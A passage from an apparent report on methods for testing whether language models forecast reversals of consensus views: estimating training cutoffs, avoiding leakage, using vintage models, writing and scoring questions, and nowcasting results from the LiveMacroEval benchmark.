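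A model might also react to the date itself. To check, the researchers set the limit at August 2025 and varied the forecast date up to 2035. The forecasts changed somewhat, and some of Qwen3's growth forecasts varied with the season, but most of these changes were smaller than those between real and false dates. Passing the test also wouldn't prove that a model isn't using later knowledge, because the same knowledge could leak into both forecasts.

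### Finding the effective cutoff

Questions about events after a model's training cutoff avoid these problems, provided the tester knows the actual cutoff. Stated cutoff dates can be wrong by years, and training data become sparser as the cutoff approaches.

van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, estimate the date from grammar. They give the model the words "In 1960 there" and look at the probabilities of the next word. After 1960, "was" is much more likely than "will". They repeat this for every year from 1950 to 2050 and take the first year in which the present and future forms become more likely than the past ones:

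$$\hat{y} = \min\{\,y : p_y(\text{was, were}) < p_y(\text{is, are, will})\,\}$$

The estimate was off by an average of 0.85 years on 13 base models, which haven't had the later training that turns models into chatbots. Adding a month to the prompt ("In 2023 April there") reduced the average error to 0.75 years. An older method, which finds the date when perplexity is lowest across successive versions of Wikipedia pages, was off by 2.71 years. Llama 3.1 8B's training data ended in December 2023. The year-only prompt put the end in 2022, the prompt with the month put it in April 2023, and the perplexity method put it in May 2019.

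The direction of the errors matters more to a tester than the average error, because an estimate that is too early lets in questions whose answers the model has seen. The year-only estimate was too early for eight of the 13 models and too late for only one. The largest early error was two years, so leaving a two-year gap after the estimated cutoff would have been enough for all 13. The version with months had smaller early errors but put the cutoff of one model, OLMo2-7B, in January 2029, so it is worth running both.

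The method requires the probabilities of individual words, which commercial chatbots often don't provide. A tester can instead ask for facts that only memory could supply, such as the closing value of a share index on each date, and see when the correct answers stop. Eliseev and Seleznev suggest the simpler rule of counting only events after the model's release.

The grammar test also shows that a prompt changes little. When van Adrichem and colleagues told models that it was a different year, the models repeated that year in 94.6 per cent of cases, but the year implied by their verb tenses moved to the new date in only 1.7 per cent. This fits the finding that a model can comply with a stated date while its forecasts still draw on later events, although the test measures tense rather than knowledge of events.

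### Questions that nobody has answered yet

Post-cutoff questions are scarce, and *Hindcast* (2026) notes that a question that is safe for this year's models leaks into the training data of next year's. Comparing several models on the same questions makes the shortage worse, because the questions must come after the latest of their cutoffs. Older models have more usable questions, but they may be weaker forecasters. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) cites evidence that larger models memorise more, which puts them at greater risk of leakage when a question falls before the cutoff.

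The shortage is severe for reversals. If five per cent of dominant views fail in a given year, a set of 200 questions covering that year would contain about ten reversals, and a set of 40 about two. A tester could hardly tell from two cases whether a model underestimates reversals or was unlucky.

Letting the model search the web brings leakage back. A page published in 2024 may have been updated later, and a search engine's date filter may not catch the change. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) also includes rules for subtler leaks, such as a mention of an organisation that didn't exist on the forecast date.

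Filtering search results reduces leaks of later facts but doesn't eliminate them. *OracleProto* (2026) describes an audit of 10,000 search results that had passed a filter, of which 137, or 1.37 per cent, still reported facts from after the limit. If a model reads 50 such results for one forecast and the leaks are independent, the chance that at least one contains a leak is about 50 per cent. Most leaked facts may be irrelevant to the question, but a report that a consensus has collapsed would be directly relevant to a forecast about that consensus.

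A safer design gives the model a closed archive. In *FutureSim* (2026), models forecast 330 events from January to March 2026 while software added news articles to a folder one simulated day at a time. The models could read the folder but couldn't search the live web.

A model cannot know the outcome of a live question, even if it can search freely, because no text contains the outcome yet. Live questions are also the only way to test views that are dominant today, such as the belief that AI capabilities rise with compute. But testing whether a consensus will fail within five years may take the full five years, and by then the developer will probably have replaced the model. For this reason, researchers mostly use questions that resolve sooner, as in the live tests on economic data, but reversals are rarer over short periods.

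### Models that end in 1913 or 1930

A tester can use one vintage model to study many reversals whose outcomes are now known. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) released such a model in *Introducing talkie*. It has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. In principle, a tester could ask it about the Depression, the gold standard or the future of the British Empire, and its training data would not contain the outcomes.

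Levine and colleagues measured the model's surprisal, in bits per byte, on nearly 5,000 short descriptions of events from a *New York Times* feature on historical anniversaries. Like bits per character, bits per byte divides surprisal by the length of the text.

Average surprisal rose for events after the cutoff, most of all for those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. The paper calls this an early attempt to study how such a model anticipates the future.

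The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that the model said a second world war was not coming, because "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away." This looks like a 1920s hope turned into a forecast. But in the same answer the model warned of "smouldering animosities" in Europe, named Italy and Yugoslavia as a possible flashpoint, and said a spark might come at any moment. It gave no probability, and other runs or wordings might have produced different answers, so this anecdote can't show whether the model's odds were worse than those of a sensible person in 1930.

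The model also predicted that steamships would link London and New York in ten days by 2026, though the fastest liners already crossed the Atlantic in about five days by 1930. A cutoff date marks the end of the training text, but the text may be much older on average, so a vintage model doesn't necessarily reflect what people thought in its final year. TypewriterLM, a model with a 1913 cutoff, was trained mostly on books published between 1800 and 1900. If it predicts that a Victorian trend will continue, the consensus it reflects may have ended before 1913.

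### What can go wrong with a vintage model

Archives of old text also contain newer text. An early version of talkie named Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and listed his legislation. The released version can give some information about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Apparent foresight about the 1930s and 1940s is therefore suspect, and the surprisal measured for those decades may be too low.

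Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, checked TypewriterLM more thoroughly. They collected 2,344 events from Wikipedia timelines covering 1700 to 2025. Surprisal began to rise around the cutoff for TypewriterLM and other vintage models, but stayed flat for a modern one. They then asked the models to explain 1,744 of the events and give the year. A version of TypewriterLM trained to answer questions was right about 6.2 per cent of the events before its cutoff and 0.1 per cent of those after it. When the year was ignored, the figures were 20.3 and 0.6 per cent.

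Talkie's low recall rates for events after its cutoff are encouraging but hard to interpret, because it also failed to recall most events from before the cutoff. It recalled 34.5 per cent of the earlier events and none of the later ones on the strict standard, although its developers had found that it contained information about some events after the cutoff.

Luo and colleagues traced two leaks, mentions of the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the Civil Rights Act of 1964, to periodicals that began before 1913. The library catalogue gave the year each series started, so later volumes passed the date filter. However, genuine period documents can also mention much later years. Kocur (2026), in *Wieszcz-XIX*, found such documents in the text for a set of Polish models with a 1918 cutoff, including a 1908 loan with payments running until 1968. A stricter filter that deleted every text with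 a future date would remove these, along with many of the period's own forecasts, which a forecasting test needs.

Vintage models are also weak, partly because they are small by current standards and partly because scanning errors make old text harder to learn from. In controlled tests by Levine and colleagues, models trained on conventionally scanned text achieved only 30 per cent of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions with the same computing power. Simple cleaning raised this to 70 per cent. If a vintage model gives a reversal too little probability, it may be treating the dominant view as structural, or it may just be bad at weighing evidence.

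Levine and colleagues built a useful control, a "modern twin" of talkie with the same design but trained on web text. The twin outperformed talkie on standard tests, but removing questions that made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap. A tester could give both models invented forecasting problems that need no historical knowledge. If the twin solved them and talkie didn't, a poor forecast from talkie about a real reversal would be weak evidence that the dominant view had misled it.

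Asking about a reversal in modern English may also make a vintage model look worse than it is. Luo and colleagues rewrote the questions from a test of everyday common sense in the prose of the 1800s. The accuracy of TypewriterLM, a vintage model, rose from 36.2 to 40.0 per cent, while the accuracy of Qwen3-4B, a modern model, fell from 66.2 to 54.0 per cent.

### Why surprisal is not a forecast probability

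The rise in talkie's surprisal after 1930 does not show that it considered later events improbable. Its surprisal at a description reflects both the event and the way someone chose to describe it. Loosely,

$$-\log_2 p(\text{description}) = -\log_2 p(\text{event}) - \log_2 p(\text{wording}\mid\text{event})$$

As in the earlier news article example, the first term makes little difference to the total. Forecasting 1 per cent instead of 50 per cent adds only about 5.6 bits.

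New words have a much bigger effect. In Kocur's largest model, words that entered Polish after 1918 took about 3.1 more bits per byte to encode than words of the period. If the same is true of English, one unfamiliar ten-letter word adds about 31 bits, more than five times the difference between the two forecasts. Descriptions of the 1950s and 1960s are full of such words, so vocabulary alone might explain the rise. The descriptions also covered only events that happened, so the average can't show whether the model assigned them a lower probability than events that didn't. A tester would need to compare them with matched descriptions of events that never happened, written in words people already used in 1930.

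Even then, a model's probabilities for text may not match what it says when asked. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 866 questions about how people wrote and reasoned between 1831 and 1930. Vintage models did best when the researchers compared the probabilities they assigned to given answers, but commercial models did better when each model had to write its own answer. A tester who wants a forecast from a vintage model should therefore ask it for a probability, and use simpler questions to check that it can state probabilities sensibly.

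Post-cutoff and live questions are the best available choices for a current commercial model. Vintage models will suit the study of many past reversals once they can give usable probabilities.

| Method | Strength | Cost | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling the model to ignore later knowledge | Works with any model and any past reversal | Almost nothing | The tester mistakes memory for foresight, or imitation of a past forecaster for a real failure |
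| Post-cutoff questions | The outcome is absent from the training data, and the tester can score answers at once | A small supply of questions that shrinks with each new model | The tester sets the cutoff too early, or a web search reveals the outcome |
| Live questions | No source contains the outcome, so the model can search freely | Months or years of waiting | The tester draws conclusions from too few reversals |
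| Vintage models | One model can face many historical reversals with known outcomes | Cleaning old archives and training a model from scratch | The tester mistakes weakness or unfamiliar wording for a failure to foresee, or leaked text for foresight |

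## Writing and scoring questions about reversals

A test that keeps the outcome from the model can still mislead if the tester chooses the questions badly. If the tester asks only about famous failures of expert opinion, the model will probably give most of those reversals a low probability, but so would nearly any sensible forecaster. A fair test also needs views that people held just as firmly and turned out to be right.

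### Turning a dominant view into a question

The tester starts by listing the views that dominated a field at the model's cutoff, using texts from that time rather than memory, because people remember the consensuses that collapsed and forget most of the others. The tester can, for example, draw a random sample of articles, textbooks and official reports from the year before the cutoff and write down every claim about a lasting trend. A claim counts as dominant if at least 80 per cent of the texts that take a position on it support it. The threshold is arbitrary, but fixing it in advance prevents the tester from lowering it later to admit a favourite example.

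Language models can write some of the questions. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, gave language-model agents 2,500 pieces of text, mostly news articles, as starting points. The agents searched the web and drafted 14,073 questions. Other agents then checked the quality of each draft, whether it was ambiguous and whether anyone could establish the answer, and 1,499 questions passed. Without starting texts, models tended to repeat themselves or choose topics too broad for a precise question. In a test of reversals, the sampled documents would serve as the starting texts.

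A view such as "electric cars will keep gaining ground" is too vague to score. One question from Bosse and colleagues was whether battery-electric cars would make up at least 6.5 per cent of new registrations in Italy in November 2025, which fixes the quantity, place, month and threshold. A reversal question on the same subject could be whether the share will be lower in 2027 than in 2026. The question should include the publisher of the figures and a rule for scoring it if they are never published. The tester also has to decide whether a plateau counts as a reversal or only a fall.

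Missing data are a common problem. An expert checked 100 of the questions by hand and decided that three had no valid answer. A government shutdown had stopped data collection for one, and the sources named in the other two didn't publish the figures.

Deadlines also affect the results. Bosse and colleagues noticed that when a large institution had announced a plan, questions about whether it would happen within three months almost always resolved "no". Similarly, a consensus can be failing but not yet have failed by the deadline. Using the same one or two time spans for every view gives them all equal time to fail.

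The deadline must also have passed by the time of scoring. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, give the example of a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. Anyone scoring it in 2025 could only have recorded a "no", since she would have turned 100 in 2026. Similarly, if a test scored today asks whether a view will fail before 2036, the only answer that can be scored is that it already has. A model that knows it is taking such a test could work out the answer without forecasting.

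### Fixing the list and asking both ways

Before looking at any outcome, the tester deposits the full list of questions somewhere that date-stamps it, along with the thresholds, sources, deadlines and scoring method. This is harder for historical events, because the tester may already know the outcomes. The tester has less choice over which questions to include if they sample documents at random and write a question for every view that qualifies. Every question stays in the test, whatever its outcome.

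The model answers two versions of each question, in separate conversations. One is whether the share will be lower in 2027 than in 2026, and the other is whether it will be at least as high. The two probabilities should add up to 100 per cent. If they don't, the model may be biased towards "yes" or "no".

Language models often favour one answer regardless of what it means, but this bias differs between models. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, put about 38,000 variations of questions on legal texts to five models. When the English questions offered "yes" or "no" instead of two named options, the models chose the second option, now "no", 31 to 203 per cent more often. Four of the five also leaned towards "no" when asked whether they disagreed, even though "no" then meant the opposite. Braun found no clear pattern in German or Polish, and the models were classifying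 legal clauses rather than forecasting.

Forecasting studies have found that models lean toward "yes". In the tests by Bosse and colleagues, the models' average forecasts lay between 37 and 42 per cent, but only 29.2 per cent of the questions resolved "yes". *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found some models strongly inclined to "yes" and others to "no". Its test pairs each question with its negation, so a model that always gives the same answer scores zero.

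Suppose the habit adds the same amount to both answers. If $a$ is the probability the model gives to the reversal and $b$ the probability it gives to the view holding, the tester can remove the habit by averaging:

$$r = \frac{a + (1-b)}{2}$$

Suppose a model gives a 3 per cent chance that the view will be reversed and an 87 per cent chance that it won't. The answers total 90 instead of 100, and adding half of the missing 10 points to each gives a corrected probability of reversal of 8 per cent. A tester who had asked only the first question would have thought the model far more confident in the view than it was. The correction is rough, because a habit of giving low answers can't push a probability below zero.

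A model may also give different answers to the same question. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends asking each question several times and averaging the results. Each average counts as one observation, so 20 questions asked ten times each still give a sample size of 20.

### The Brier score

For a set of $N$ questions about reversals, the Brier score is

$$\mathrm{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

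Here $p_i$ is the probability of reversal that the model gave on question $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 if the reversal happened and 0 if it didn't. A lower score is better.

Take 100 questions, of which 15 end in reversal. A model that always says 5 per cent scores

$$\frac{15(0.05-1)^2 + 85(0.05-0)^2}{100} = 0.1375$$

while a model that always says 15 per cent scores 0.1275. The first model expects a third as many reversals as there were, yet the scores differ by only 0.01.

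Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 5 per cent of the views to which it gives a 5 per cent chance of failing do fail. Sorting the forecasts into $K$ bins of similar probabilities splits the Brier score into three terms, a formula that Bosse and colleagues used:

$$\mathrm{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{K} n_k(f_k-o_k)^2 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{K} n_k(o_k-\bar o)^2 + \bar o(1-\bar o)$$

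Bin $k$ contains $n_k$ forecasts with mean $f_k$, and a share $o_k$ of its questions ended in reversal. The share across all questions is $\bar o$. The split is exact when all forecasts within each bin are equal. The first term is the calibration error. The second, called refinement, grows as the forecaster gets better at separating views that fail from views that hold. The third depends only on the questions.

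The model that always forecasts 5 per cent has a calibration error of $(0.05-0.15)^2 = 0.01$ and no refinement. The third term, which depends only on the questions, is 0.1275, so the model's bias accounts for very little of its score.

Good refinement can outweigh the bias. Suppose a third model forecasts a 17 per cent chance of reversal for 20 of the views and a 2 per cent chance for the other 80. In the first group 11 views fail, and in the second group 4 do. The model underestimates reversals in both groups, and its average forecast is again 5 per cent, but it scores about 0.117, which is better than the model that always gives the correct overall rate.

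Comparing the mean forecast of 5 per cent with the observed frequency of 15 per cent shows the bias immediately. In a real example, from tests by Bosse and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.134, far better than the 0.207 it would have got by answering 29.2 per cent every time. Yet the models' average forecasts, including Gemini's, were about 8 to 13 percentage points too high.

The means can agree even when the forecasts are poor, so the tester also needs the bins. Ten bins of equal width would put forecasts of 1 per cent and 9 per cent together. That difference matters for rare reversals, so the lowest bins should be narrower.

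Calibration alone is not enough either. Paleka and colleagues imagine 100 questions, one for each cardinal who might become pope. Answering 1 per cent every time gives perfect calibration. A forecaster who gives 10 per cent to five front-runners, including the winner, and 0.5 per cent to everyone else has worse calibration but much more useful forecasts. The second forecaster also has the better Brier score, 0.0085 against 0.0099 (lower is better).

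They also recommend reporting a logarithmic score, which penalises forecasters by the negative logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. In the example with 15 reversals, always forecasting 5 per cent gives a penalty of 0.49 and always forecasting 15 per cent gives 0.42, a wider relative gap than under the Brier score. A single forecast of zero before a reversal makes the penalty infinite, which may be too harsh if someone recorded the outcome wrongly.

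Brier scores from different tests are not comparable, because they depend on how often the views tested fail. A forecaster who always gives the correct rate $b$ expects a score of $b(1-b)$, which is 0.0475 if 5 per cent of views fail and 0.25 if half do. Reversal questions should also be scored separately from a general forecasting test, where they have little effect on the average score. Paleka and colleagues consider a test with 50 rare events, each with a 5 per cent chance, and 50 events with even chances. Perfect forecasts on all the rare events bring the average score to 0.125. A forecaster who gives only the base rate for the rare events, but improves from 0.25 to 0.15 on the others, brings it to about 0.10.

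Wrongly recorded outcomes distort the results more when reversals are rare. If 5 per cent of views are reversed and the tester records 5 per cent of outcomes the wrong way round, the apparent reversal rate is 9.5 per cent. A well-calibrated model would then seem to underestimate the rate by almost half. Checking every recorded reversal by hand would remove nearly all of this error. Bosse and colleagues report that careful manual checks took an average of 13 minutes per question.

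### Comparing the model with simple baselines

The usual measure of skill is the proportion by which a forecaster improves on a baseline's Brier score:

$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{BS}_{\text{model}}}{\mathrm{BS}_{\text{baseline}}}$$

The no-change baseline gives every reversal a probability of zero, so its Brier score equals the share of views that were reversed, here 0.15. The model that always forecasts 5 per cent has a skill score of 8 per cent against this baseline, so a model can beat the baseline while badly underestimating the chance of reversal.

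A trend baseline extends the recent trend and uses past forecast errors to estimate the uncertainty. Suppose an index stands at 100 and has been rising by 10 a year, and the errors of earlier trend forecasts had a standard deviation of 10. The forecast for next year is 110. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the chance that the index will be no higher than today is about 16 per cent. This calculation uses no opinions about the index, so if a model gives a probability of 2 per cent, there should be a reason for the much lower figure.

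For an index that has been rising, "no change" can mean either that the rise continues or that the index stays at 100. With the same error margin, the second reading gives a 50 per cent chance that the index will be no higher next year, so the tester has to say which reading the baseline uses.

Which baseline is harder to beat depends on the data. When Thomas and colleagues forecast language models' test scores, assuming no change worked well. For forecasts a month ahead, though, all five methods that modelled the path of the scores did better, including simple linear extrapolation. A tester should therefore report skill against both baselines.

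### The forecaster's dilemma

Scoring a model only on the 15 reversals that happened would reward it for always predicting reversal. A forecaster who did so with certainty would get a perfect score, while the model that always gives reversal a 5 per cent chance would score 0.9025, which looks very poor.

| Forecaster | Mean forecast | Brier score, all 100 | Skill against no change | Brier score, 15 reversals only |
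|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0% (no change) | 0% | 0.150 | 0% | 1.000 |
| Always 5% | 5% | 0.1375 | 8% | 0.9025 |
| Always 15% | 15% | 0.1275 | 15% | 0.7225 |
| 17% for 20 views, 2% for 80 | 5% | 0.117 | 22% | 0.761 |
| Always 100% | 100% | 0.850 | −467% | 0.000 |

If people judge forecasters only after disasters, a forecaster can look good by predicting disaster every time. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) named this problem in *Forecaster's Dilemma*. After the financial crisis of 2007–2008, for example, newspapers celebrated economists who had predicted it.

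One simulation drew 10,000 values from a process in which a third of the variance was predictable. A "perfect" forecaster knew the predictable part. An "extremist" knew it too but added 2.5 to every forecast. Over all the values, the perfect forecaster had a mean squared error of 0.67 and the extremist 6.96. On the highest 5 per cent of values alone, the extremist had the lower error, 1.61 against 2.12.

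The same problem appeared in real forecasts of American economic growth from 1985 to 2011. A statistical model whose parameters and volatility could change over time scored better than a simpler one over the whole period, but worse when only the weakest tenth of quarters counted. Even more strangely, when only the quarters with the highest inflation counted, all four models in the comparison seemed better at forecasting inflation four quarters ahead than in the current quarter.

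The mathematics is short for a yes-or-no question. Suppose a forecaster believes that a reversal has probability $p$, and the tester gives reversals $w$ times the weight of other outcomes. The forecast that minimises the expected score is

$$q^* = \frac{wp}{wp + 1 - p}$$

With equal weights, $q^*$ equals $p$, so the forecaster does best by reporting the probability it believes. As the weight on reversals grows, $q^*$ approaches 100 per cent.

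Balanced test sets have the same flaw. A tester might pick 15 views that failed and 15 that held. If the real failure rate is 15 per cent, this selection raises the ratio of reversals to other views to 5.7 times its real value, and the best forecast becomes 50 per cent. A well-calibrated model that forecasts 15 per cent would seem to underestimate reversals by a factor of more than three.

The extremist's advantage disappears when the outcome is easy to predict. In the simulation, the normal ranking returned once most of the variance was predictable. Reversals of a consensus are hard to predict, so they are among the cases where the dilemma does the most harm.

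Lerch and colleagues conclude that the only remedy is to score all the cases. Evaluators can safely group questions by the model's forecast, as calibration bins do, but not by outcome. Lerch and colleagues also tested scoring rules that emphasise extreme outcomes without rewarding dishonesty. These were usually no better at distinguishing good forecasts from bad ones, and where extreme outcomes were very rare, they could favour whichever forecaster thought such outcomes least likely.

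A small test of reversals carries the same risk. If 5 per cent of views fail, a set of 20 questions has a 36 per cent chance of containing no reversals. The most overconfident model would then get the best score.

The average forecasts for the two outcomes can still be useful if the tester reports them together. The third model in the example gave an average probability of reversal of 13 per cent for the views that failed and 3.6 per cent for the views that held. It distinguished the two kinds to some extent, even though its probabilities were far too low.

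### How many questions a test needs

A tester can check whether a model's average forecast of 5 per cent is too low by counting the reversals that occur. A common standard is to reject the forecast if that many or more reversals would occur less than 5 per cent of the time if the forecast were correct. The binomial distribution gives the number of reversals required, assuming the questions are independent and all carry the same risk.

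| Questions | Reversals needed to reject 5% | Chance of seeing that many if the true rate is 15% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 35% |
| 50 | 6 | 78% |
| 100 | 10 | 94% |

With 20 questions, the tester would usually miss a threefold error. With 100, the tester would usually catch it. If 15 of the 100 views fail, Miller's formula for the standard error of a proportion gives

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.15 \times 0.85}{100}} \approx 0.036$$

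so the 95 per cent interval for the true rate runs from about 8 to 22 per cent and excludes 5.

Comparing the mean forecast with the observed frequency is a clearer check for this bias than comparing Brier scores, and it needs far fewer questions. Always forecasting 5 per cent scores worse than always forecasting 15 per cent by 0.18 on each reversal but better by 0.02 on every other question. Over 100 questions with 15 reversals, the 5 per cent forecasts score worse by an average of 0.01, with a standard error of about 0.007, so chance could explain the difference. A tester would need about 400 questions for an 80 per cent chance of finding a significant difference in Brier scores.

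Simulations also show that it takes many questions for scores to distinguish better forecasters from worse ones. Metaculus Journal's *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World* simulated tournaments between a forecaster who knew every true probability and others whose forecasts contained random errors. One whose forecasts were off by 6.5 percentage points on average still won about 24 per cent of tournaments with 50 questions. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, by a participant in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, estimates that it takes about 100 questions to tell accurate people from lucky ones.

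A tester might also compare two observed rates, such as how often views failed in physics and in medicine. An 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between rates of 5 and 15 per cent requires about 140 questions in each field. This figure comes from the standard normal approximation, which *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, also uses. The library also corrects for multiple comparisons, because a tester who tries 20 models should expect about one to look biased by chance.

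All these numbers assume that one outcome says nothing about the others, but a war, a pandemic or a financial crisis can overturn many views at once. If $n$ questions fall into groups of $m$, and outcomes within a group have correlation $\rho$, the effective number is roughly

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

If outcomes within each group have a correlation of 0.3, 100 questions in groups of ten are equivalent to 27 independent questions. If a single event settles each group, they are equivalent to only ten, and the interval around 15 per cent then runs from zero to about 37 per cent, so it no longer rules out 5 per cent.

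Miller adjusts for this with clustered standard errors, which account for how much scores within a group vary together. On one reading-comprehension test with many questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one, equivalent to having about a ninth as many questions.

Questions with different wording can still depend on the same event. Bosse and colleagues compared random pairs of questions on the same topic and found that 70 per cent concerned completely different events or organisations. But 121 of their 1,499 questions were about diplomacy over the war in Gaza, and one ceasefire could have settled many of them. Before knowing the outcomes, a tester should group questions by the events that could decide them.

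When many questions depend on the same event, scoring can also reward gambling on its outcome. Many questions about American politics in 2025, for example, depended on the 2024 election. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster who treated one election result as certain had a good chance of finishing either first or last. They suggest testing over several separate periods, each with its own forecast date, so that no single event decides the whole test.

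### Signs of a faulty test

An unusually high share of reversals suggests that someone chose the questions with hindsight, as do questions too specific for anyone to have asked beforehand. In a set generated from news reports, Paleka and colleagues found a question about whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit. They estimated, admittedly subjectively, that over 90 per cent of the set had the same problem. Even weak text classifiers answered more than 80 per cent of the set's yes-or-no questions correctly. A tester can run a similar check by giving the questions to a simple program with no knowledge of events, which should not be able to pick out the reversals from the wording.

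Writing questions with hindsight can also leave some out. After a company closes, journalists stop writing about it, so a question set built from later news is unlikely to include one about its revenue, although that was a reasonable question before the closure. Questions about a failed view could be missing for the same reason if people stopped discussing it.

Vague questions lead to disagreement about the answers, so the tester can have two people who haven't seen the forecasts each decide the outcomes, and report how often they differ. Three agents that Bosse and colleagues used to decide outcomes disagreed on 8.7 per cent of the questions. But agreement doesn't prove that a question is clear. The agents would not have declared any of the questions invalid, while the human expert rejected three in a sample of 100.

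The lack of a baseline is the easiest fault to spot. A study might report that a model "missed" all 15 reversals because it never gave one a probability above 50 per cent. By that standard, a perfectly calibrated forecaster who said 15 per cent every time would also have missed all 15.

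## Results from economics and current events

Economic statistics are well suited to testing whether language models can forecast reversals, because government agencies publish them on fixed dates and surveys record what professional economists expected beforehand. When a model fails to predict a reversal, testers can check whether economists with similar information predicted it.

### Nowcasts of sixteen indicators

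In *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?*, researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology and the University of California San Diego tested language models on nowcasting, or estimating a statistic for the current or just-finished month or quarter before its official release. Their benchmark, LiveMacroEval, covers sixteen American indicators, including inflation, GDP and retail sales. The researchers ran GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen3-235B and Qwen3-80B as agents that could search the web several times before answering. Each agent estimated each indicator again every hour until that indicator was released. The releases fell between December 2025 and early May 2026.

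The main comparison was the median forecast in Bloomberg's survey of professional economists. The researchers also ran auto-ARIMA, a statistical method that forecasts each series from its own past values.

To combine sixteen indicators into one score, they used the stock market's reaction to each release. Let $X_i^c$ be the economists' consensus for indicator $i$, $\hat X_i$ the agent's last nowcast and $\sigma_i$ the usual size of a surprise. Data from 2010 to 2025 give $\beta_i$, the typical change in share prices for a surprise of that size. The agent's nowcast then implies a change in share prices of

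$$\hat r_i = \beta_i\,\frac{\hat X_i - X_i^c}{\sigma_i}$$

and the score is

$$\frac{SS_{\text{cons}} - SS_{\text{model}}}{SS_{\text{cons}} + SS_{\text{model}}}$$

$SS_{\text{model}}$ is the sum of the squared differences between the implied and actual changes in share prices. $SS_{\text{cons}}$ is the same sum for the consensus, which implies no surprise and therefore no change. A score of zero means the model did as well as the economists, and a positive score means it did better.

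GPT-5 scored +0.004, which is statistically a tie. Qwen3-235B scored −0.028 and Claude −0.029, while auto-ARIMA (−0.118) and Qwen3-80B (−0.122) came last.

The tie is weak evidence about forecasting reversals, because the score depends mostly on a few indicators that move the stock market. Consumer price inflation accounts for 33 per cent of the weight and a survey of manufacturers for 28 per cent. Orders for durable goods account for 0.32 per cent and industrial production for 0.08 per cent, so an agent could miss every turn in those two series with almost no effect on its score.

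An agent that repeated the economists' consensus would also score zero. The four agents don't seem to have done this. Their last nowcasts typically differed from the consensus by 0.42 times the usual surprise, and their nowcasts moved no closer to it as the release approached.

### Three turns that the agents missed

The researchers report that all four agents fail to forecast sharp monthly reversals. They give three examples, with figures showing the percentage change from the month before.

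| | Durable goods orders, February | Industrial production, March | Retail sales, March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official release | −1.4 | −0.5 | +1.7 |
| Economists' consensus | −1.2 | +0.1 | +1.4 |
| GPT-5 | −0.50 | +0.30 | +0.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.25 | +0.19 | +0.60 |
| Qwen3-235B | +0.50 | +0.20 | +0.60 |
| Qwen3-80B | +0.89 | +0.15 | +0.60 |

Economists also failed to predict the fall in industrial production. They expected slight growth and were off by 0.6 percentage points, nearly as much as the agents' average error of 0.7.

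The other two were not. Economists came within 0.2 points on durable goods and 0.3 on retail sales, while the agents missed by averages of about 1.6 and 1.2 points. (The paper's text says the agents "over-predict a decline" in durable goods, but its own figures show that they underestimated it.)

Plain extrapolation fits these two misses better than deference to a consensus does. The economists' consensus had predicted both turns, so an agent that trusted it would have forecast well. The researchers also attribute the misses to extrapolation, saying that the agents smooth towards the recent trend.

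Another possible explanation is that the agents lacked some relevant facts. A few aircraft bookings can swing durable goods orders, gasoline prices can swing retail sales, and some of the economists in the survey may use paid data that the agents couldn't see. This explanation is weaker for retail sales, since weekly gasoline prices are public. Auto-ARIMA's forecasts for the same months would help settle the question, because that method uses only the past values of each series. If its forecasts were close to the agents', extrapolation would be the likely cause, but the researchers don't list them beside the three reversals.

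These examples were also chosen because the agents had missed them, so they can't show how often agents miss a reversal. In forecasts made near the release, all four agents beat the consensus on payrolls, producer prices and a survey of service companies, on average across the February and March figures.

A later run of the benchmark, in July and August 2026, makes it look even less likely that models defer to economists. Claude Sonnet 4.5, working as a single agent, departed from the consensus by an average of 0.97 times the usual surprise, while the actual surprises averaged 0.62, and it was right about the direction 38 per cent of the time. A version in which one agent gathered figures and another checked them independently was more cautious, with average departures of 0.26, and was right about the direction 54 per cent of the time. It scored +0.020 against −0.080 for the single agent,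 but with only a month of releases the difference was not significant.

### Four responses to one inflation shock

American consumer prices rose 3.3 per cent in the year to March 2026, after gasoline prices jumped 21.2 per cent in one month. The agents had been estimating this figure for days before its release on April 10.

| Agent | Median nowcast, April 2–7 | Last nowcast | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
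| GPT-5 | 2.50% | 3.30% | 0.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.65% | 3.42% | +0.12 |
| Qwen3-235B | 3.10% | 3.20% | −0.10 |
| Qwen3-80B | 2.65% | 2.70% | −0.60 |

On April 8, a government report showed that gasoline stocks had fallen more than expected, and the Federal Reserve published minutes that warned of higher inflation. GPT-5 raised its inflation estimate to about 3 per cent that day and reached the correct figure before the release. Qwen3-80B's estimate stayed between 2.6 and 2.7 per cent throughout. The researchers think the model was following core inflation, which leaves out food and energy and was 2.6 per cent.

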